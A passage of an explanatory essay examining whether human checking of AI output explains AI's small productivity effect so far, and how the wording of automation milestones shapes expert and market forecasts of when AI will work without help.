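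A better experiment would give everyone the same AI and work, but give half of them a tool that automatically checks part of the output. If checking is the bottleneck, that half should get much more done. Investment firms could try this with software that compares a brief's figures with the published accounts.

### What surveys of checking time can and can't tell us

Workers report spending a lot of time checking AI output. Hale (2026), in *Workers are spending hours every week 'botsitting'*, describes employees who get work done faster with AI and then have to go back and fix it. Wilkins (2026), in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*, summarizes an article by Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at Georgia Tech. Feigh points out that people usually know when a draft is finished, but reviewers have trouble deciding when to stop because they don't know whether there is an error,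 where it might be or what it would look like.

But the hours people spend checking AI's work need to be compared with the hours it saves them. Suppose an analyst spends four hours a week reviewing AI drafts. If reviewing takes 27% as long as doing the work, as in GDPval, those four hours cover almost 15 hours' worth of work. She would save up to 11 hours a week, but a survey that measured only checking time would count her as losing half a day to AI. Long hours of checking can therefore be a sign that people are using AI heavily and benefiting from it.

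Wilkins also mentions an analysis in which workers who checked their AI output spent more time than colleagues who didn't use AI. That is closer to the right comparison, but the two groups may have had different jobs. People with difficult or important work might be more likely both to use AI and to check its output carefully.

Surveys can also miss some of the time spent checking. Wilkins describes "workslop", AI-generated reports and memos that look passable but leave colleagues to sort out the problems. The employee who sends one saves time and leaves the checking to a colleague who hasn't used AI. A firm would have to count the hours of everyone who handled the memo to find out whether AI had saved any time.

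### Five other explanations

**Slow adoption.** Carollo and colleagues find that most firms use AI only lightly or not at all, though use is growing rapidly. A year earlier, the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) described AI's minimal effect on total productivity as expected while so few firms used it. Furman told Feng that perhaps 10% of firms have worked out how to use AI and gained a lot from it.

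**Reorganization costs.** Furman also described firms that have become less productive because they hired people to work out what to do with AI and have nothing to show for it yet. This is the falling part of the J-curve. Suppose, for illustration, that a tenth of the economy has become 10% more productive, another tenth is 5% less productive while it learns, and the rest hasn't changed. The total gain is then 0.5%, which happens to match Furman's estimate, even though some firms have gained twenty times as much.

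Human checking can be a weak link, a step that limits how much the whole process produces, and Catalini and colleagues call it the ultimate one. But the weak link could instead be a slow regulator, a shortage of electricians or a client who reads only one brief a week. In those cases, a firm that automated its checking would get no more done.

**Official statistics miss some of the gains from AI.** If AI lets a firm write better briefs for the same fee, clients benefit but recorded output may not change. The statistics also leave out most of the work that firms put into reorganizing. But they include counterfeit output, which has no value. We don't know which error is larger.

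**The gains may be too recent to show.** In Federal Reserve research reported by Fortune (2026), executives thought AI had raised productivity more than researchers could find in measures such as company revenue. The researchers attributed the gap to "delayed output realizations". San Francisco Fed researchers suggest that we may be early in a boom that becomes clear only in retrospect, as people were in the mid-1990s. That could be right, but the executives may instead have overestimated the gains. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial overestimated how much AI helped them, and executives are even further from the work.

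These explanations are compatible with one another, and all of them predict a small effect today. They differ in what else we should see:

| Explanation | What it predicts that the others don't |
|---|---|
| Human checking | Output rises soon after a firm gets a faster way to check, even if nothing else changes |
| Slow adoption | Firms that already use AI heavily have large gains, and the national gain grows in line with use |
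| Reorganization costs | Productivity falls in firms that adopt AI before it rises, even where work needs little checking |
| Weak links elsewhere | Faster checking doesn't raise output, and work piles up at some other step |
| Missed gains | Customers get better or cheaper results that don't appear in firms' revenue |
| Gains too recent | Output rises some time after adoption, with no further change in how firms use or check AI |

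Slow adoption has the strongest evidence so far. Furman's description of firms that are still learning also gives some support to reorganization costs, although he gave no measurements of them. The prediction about checking is probably the easiest to test, since a firm can introduce a checking tool in one office but not another. The last prediction will be hard to test while AI improves so quickly, because firms rarely keep using the same model in the same way for long.

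### How much could checking account for?

A rough calculation can compare the effect of checking with the effect of slow adoption. In August 2024, Americans used generative AI for at most 3.5% of their working hours. Suppose that firms now use it for 5% of all work. The table shows how much more the economy could produce with the same hours, assuming, as Amdahl's law does, that the rest of the work still limits the total:

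| Share of work done with AI | 1.4-fold speedup | 3.7-fold speedup | No human time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.4% | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| 34% (all computer work) | 11% | 33% | 52% |

The first two speedups come from GDPval. The first is GPT-5's result with repeated tries, and the second is the maximum speedup if every draft were flawless but an expert still reviewed it.

When AI is used for 5% of work, the gain would be almost four times as large if AI needed no human time for checking and repair, but it would still be only about 5%. If firms extended AI to all computer work and people kept reviewing it as slowly as in the first column, the gain would be 11%. Broader use would therefore add more than removing people from the work that already uses AI, which is the main reason to think that checking explains only a minority of the shortfall at present.

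But the calculation treats adoption and checking as separate, and they may not be. A law firm might avoid AI because its lawyers would have to check every citation. Catalini and colleagues note that the first widely used AI products were ones whose output people can judge in seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code. If firms haven't used AI for other work because checking would take too long, then checking explains some of the slow adoption. Surveys of how many firms use AI can't separate this effect from other causes of slow adoption. Asking firms why they gave up on AI for a particular job would be more useful.

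Furman thinks most firms haven't started using AI yet, and that they would have a lot to gain even if the models stopped improving. If he is right, output should rise as they catch up. But if firms came to use AI for all computer work and the total gain was still only 1.4%, AI would be saving only about 4% of the time the work took before. Slow adoption could no longer explain so small a gain. Some of the benefit might be in better products that the statistics don't count, but human checking would become a much more plausible explanation.

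## How much do forecasts change when the milestone requires work without help?

AI's effect on output is still small, so we have to rely on forecasts of when it will be large. The forecast dates range from 2027 to 2116, and much of that spread comes from differences in the questions forecasters were asked.

### All tasks or all occupations

The research group AI Impacts has asked AI researchers the same two questions since 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first round, which had 352 respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the late 2023 round, which had 2,778.

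AI Impacts asked researchers about two milestones and told them to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. "High-level machine intelligence" arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". "Full automation of labor" arrives when unaided machines could do the same for every occupation.

| Survey | Even odds for all tasks | Even odds for all occupations |
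|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | About 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Occupations consist of tasks, so the forecast dates for automating all tasks and all occupations should be close, but in 2023 they were 69 years apart. In *AI Impacts Survey*, thezvi asks whether researchers really expect AI to surpass us at everything and then sit unused for generations. The words "unaided machines" can't explain the gap, because they are in both questions.

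Grace and colleagues don't know what does explain it, but they suggest several possibilities:

- Only the question about tasks told researchers to assume that science continues without major disruption.
- Before the question about occupations, researchers had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name a job likely to be among the last. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away.
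- Some may have included physical work when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks.
- Some may have estimated when firms would actually automate occupations, despite the instruction.

Forecasts also depended on the question's format. AI Impacts got a forecast of 17 years when it asked for the year in which AI would have a 50% chance of being able to do all tasks, but 34 years when it named years and asked for probabilities.

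The researchers' forecasts have also been far too late for at least one milestone. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents a later survey in which the median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. In November, Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. These surveys are better evidence of how wording affects answers than of when AI will be able to work alone.

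### Panels and prediction markets

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts when AGI would arrive. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms a top-tenth professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at up to five times the cost of a person. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert's date was 2050. The same experts expected that by 2030 AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a person eight hours. They therefore expected the milestone for all office work twenty years after the one for software.

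The 2050 date applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Allowing for the other 20%, AGI reaches even odds in roughly 2057. The experts were also predicting when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which isn't quite the same as when it will exist. The Institute corrected an earlier report for this reason, according to a note attached to its *Introducing LEAP*. The average expert had predicted that 23% of panelists would say AI had progressed rapidly by 2030, and the report had presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

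The best-known forecasting question on AGI, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), on the forecasting site Metaculus, doesn't mention work. It requires a single system to assemble a model car, pass tests of knowledge and programming, and pass for human in a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it. The median estimate was June 2033 in October 2025 and September 2032 by March 2026, according to a copy of the page kept by the Longterm Wiki. A version with the same title on the prediction market Manifold gave an average of 2036, which isn't comparable with the Metaculus median because a few very late guesses can raise an average by years.

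Another Manifold market uses the drop-in remote worker as its milestone, and its creator asked people not to bet until the wording was settled. One draft required a 90% success rate with no more supervision than an average employee gets, but allowed a person to do a "final review". An AI whose work always gets a final review is a checked assistant, so under that draft the market could have resolved as if the remote worker had arrived while people were still checking all of the AI's work.

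### Three forecasters and what they are forecasting

In July 2025 Dwarkesh Patel gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2040, according to the Limitless Podcast. In November 2026 he wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but that he now expects it by 2030 (Patel (2026), *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). He thinks AI will by then be at least as good as the best human experts in every field. Progress in mathematics changed his mind. He argues that AI research is similar to mathematics because persistence and combining known ideas can achieve a lot, and a computer can often measure the result.

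Patel (2026) does not think AI is close to doing ordinary jobs. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he calls AI "worse than humans at almost everything" and complains that it can't edit his videos. He expects AI to master AI research first, within a couple of years, and then use that skill to become good at everything else. If he is right, tests of office work could show little progress until shortly before AI can do all of it.

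Ege Erdil also now expects automation sooner. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2025, Erdil said a remote worker able to do "literally everything" was about 30 years away. By November 2026, Erdil's median for full automation was 2040 (Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). That is at least 15 years sooner, and the change is larger if "full automation" includes physical jobs. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave more than 50%.

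*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when AI will become an "automated coder", the point at which the leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The medians are November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030, assuming companies go as fast as they technically can. A company could reach this point and still find that its engineers improved the code, because the definition only compares using AI alone with using engineers alone.

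One of their methods starts from how much AI speeds up engineers who are still working:

months until the milestone = D × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is the speedup today, U is the speedup at the milestone, and D is how many months u − 1 takes to double. Kokotajlo estimates a speedup of 2 today, a speedup of 20 at the milestone and a doubling time of 5 months, which gives a forecast of May 2028. If the milestone were instead a fourfold speedup, with people still checking the code, the forecast would be April 2027, 13 months earlier. If doubling took two years, the stricter milestone would add more than five years, so the choice of milestone affects forecasts more for people who expect slow progress.

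### Forecasts of growth

A milestone based on growth sets no condition about human help. In Epoch AI's 2025 debate *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, Erdil expected US growth to exceed 5% a year by 2055 to 2060 and Matthew Barnett by 2035 to 2040, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*. Erdil's date for growth was at most a few years after Erdil's date for the remote worker, which suggests that Erdil expected the growth to follow fairly quickly from the remote worker.

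Forecasts that assume fast AI progress can differ greatly depending on whether they assume AI is able to do the work or is actually doing it. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected growth of 3.5% if AI can surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, calculate growth of 15% if AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then. The AI in the first forecast is more capable, but Karger and colleagues reminded respondents that regulation and integration could delay its use, while Korinek and colleagues assume it is used. The 15% figure also comes from a model, whereas the economists relied on judgment.

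| Forecast | Condition on human help | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder (Lifland and colleagues, 2026) | AI worth more than the engineers | Late 2027 to early 2030 |
| At least as good as the best experts in every field (Patel, 2026) | None stated | By 2030 |
| Metaculus tests (March 2026) | None on work | September 2032 |
| Full automation (Erdil, 2026) | Implied by "full" | 2040 |
| 90% of non-physical tasks (expert panel, 2026) | None stated | 2050, if before 2100 |
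| All tasks (Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey) | "Unaided machines" | 2047 |
| All occupations (same survey) | "Unaided machines" | 2116 |
| US growth above 5% (Barnett and Erdil, 2025) | None | 2035–2040 and 2055–2060 |

We can compare dates when people answered the same question, as AI Impacts' respondents did in 2022 and 2023, or Barnett and Erdil did in 2025. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) also makes a fair comparison, finding that more than half of Anthropic's staff, but only 5% of US workers, expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by 2030. But Patel's 2030 and the panel's 2050 are dates for different events, so the twenty years between them don't measure disagreement, and neither date is a forecast of growth. Todd finds that over the past 18 months most forecasters underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve but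 correctly expected no large effect on GDP, so a forecaster can be right about one and wrong about the other.

None of these forecasts isolates the effect of requiring AI to work alone. Researchers could measure that effect by asking half of a survey's respondents when AI will do a job with nobody checking its work, and the other half when AI will cut the human time needed for the same job by 90%.

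### Four ways to write the milestone

**The share of jobs AI finishes unassisted** measures autonomy directly. A developer could raise it by choosing easy jobs, splitting long jobs into short ones, or counting jobs as unassisted when an employee stepped in partway through. This share can also stay near zero while checked assistants save people most of their time. Independent testers can measure what AI could finish, as they do for the Remote Labor Index, but only employers know what it finishes in practice.

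**Human hours per unit of output** includes instruction, checking and repair. A firm can lower it by skipping checks or leaving them to its customers. The result also depends on the unit chosen. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarizes an Ars Technica report on a study in which coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because human review absorbed the gain. Human hours would have fallen per line of code but not per finished program. The Bureau of Labor Statistics already collects hours and output for whole industries, but firms would have to record them for particular jobs.

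**The number of AI workers one person oversees** shows how far a firm can expand without hiring. This number should be based on how much work the agents do, since ten agents writing one brief don't replace ten analysts. Counting agents can also overstate oversight, because a manager might be responsible for fifty agents but read the work of only three. Firms could report this number, and regulators could require it where safety is at stake, much as California collects figures on remote help for driverless cars.

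Output growth is the hardest measure to manipulate, and government statisticians already publish it. But it is easy to misread, because it includes data center construction, and a sharp rise has to last about a decade before anyone can be sure of it.

### Two invented histories

Imagine an economy in which computer work makes up 34% of all work and output would grow 2% a year without AI. People whom AI frees from computer work move to other jobs, and the other work still limits the total, as in Amdahl's law. If h is the human time an average computer job takes, as a fraction of what it took before AI, output exceeds its usual path by a factor of

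1 / (0.66 + 0.34h)

In the *faster checking* history, AI drafts every computer job from the start, but checking and repairing a draft at first takes 100 minutes, as long as doing the job by hand. That time falls by about 21% a year until it reaches 10 minutes in year 10, and stays there. A person always has to approve every job.

In the *slow adoption* history, AI that can do all computer work without checks arrives at the start. Businesses give it another tenth of their computer work each year for ten years.

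| Years from the start | Gain in output, faster checking | Gain in output, slow adoption |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14% | 7% |
| 4 | 26% | 16% |
| 6 | 34% | 26% |
| 10 | 44% | 52% |

Growth averages 5.8% a year over the decade with faster checking and 6.3% with slow adoption, so output rises sharply in both. Suppose we want to know when output will be 25% above its usual path. That happens after about four years with faster checking and six with slow adoption. The milestones give these dates:

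| Milestone | Faster checking (target: year 4) | Slow adoption (target: year 6) |
|---|---|---|
| AI can finish half of computer jobs unassisted | Never | At the start, six years early |
| AI does finish half of them unassisted | Never | Year 5, good |
| Human hours per computer job fall by half | Year 3, good | Year 5, good |
| One person oversees five workers' output | Year 7, three years late | At the start, six years early |
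| Growth averages at least 4% for a decade | Right, but not confirmed until year 10 | Right, but not confirmed until year 10 |

A forecaster who waited for unassisted work would completely miss the faster checking history, even though it makes the economy 44% larger. In the slow adoption history, a test of what AI can do gives a date six years too early, while a count of the jobs it does is only a year off. The date given by the oversight milestone depends heavily on how many workers' output one person must oversee. If that number were only two, the milestone would be reached in year 3 with faster checking, but it would still be six years early with slow adoption, because the first firms to use the AI need no one to check each job.

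Human hours do well in both histories partly because they are the only thing that changes output in the example's formula. But if every reviewer in the faster-checking history spent half as long on each draft from the first week, the milestone would arrive three years early without any improvement in the AI.
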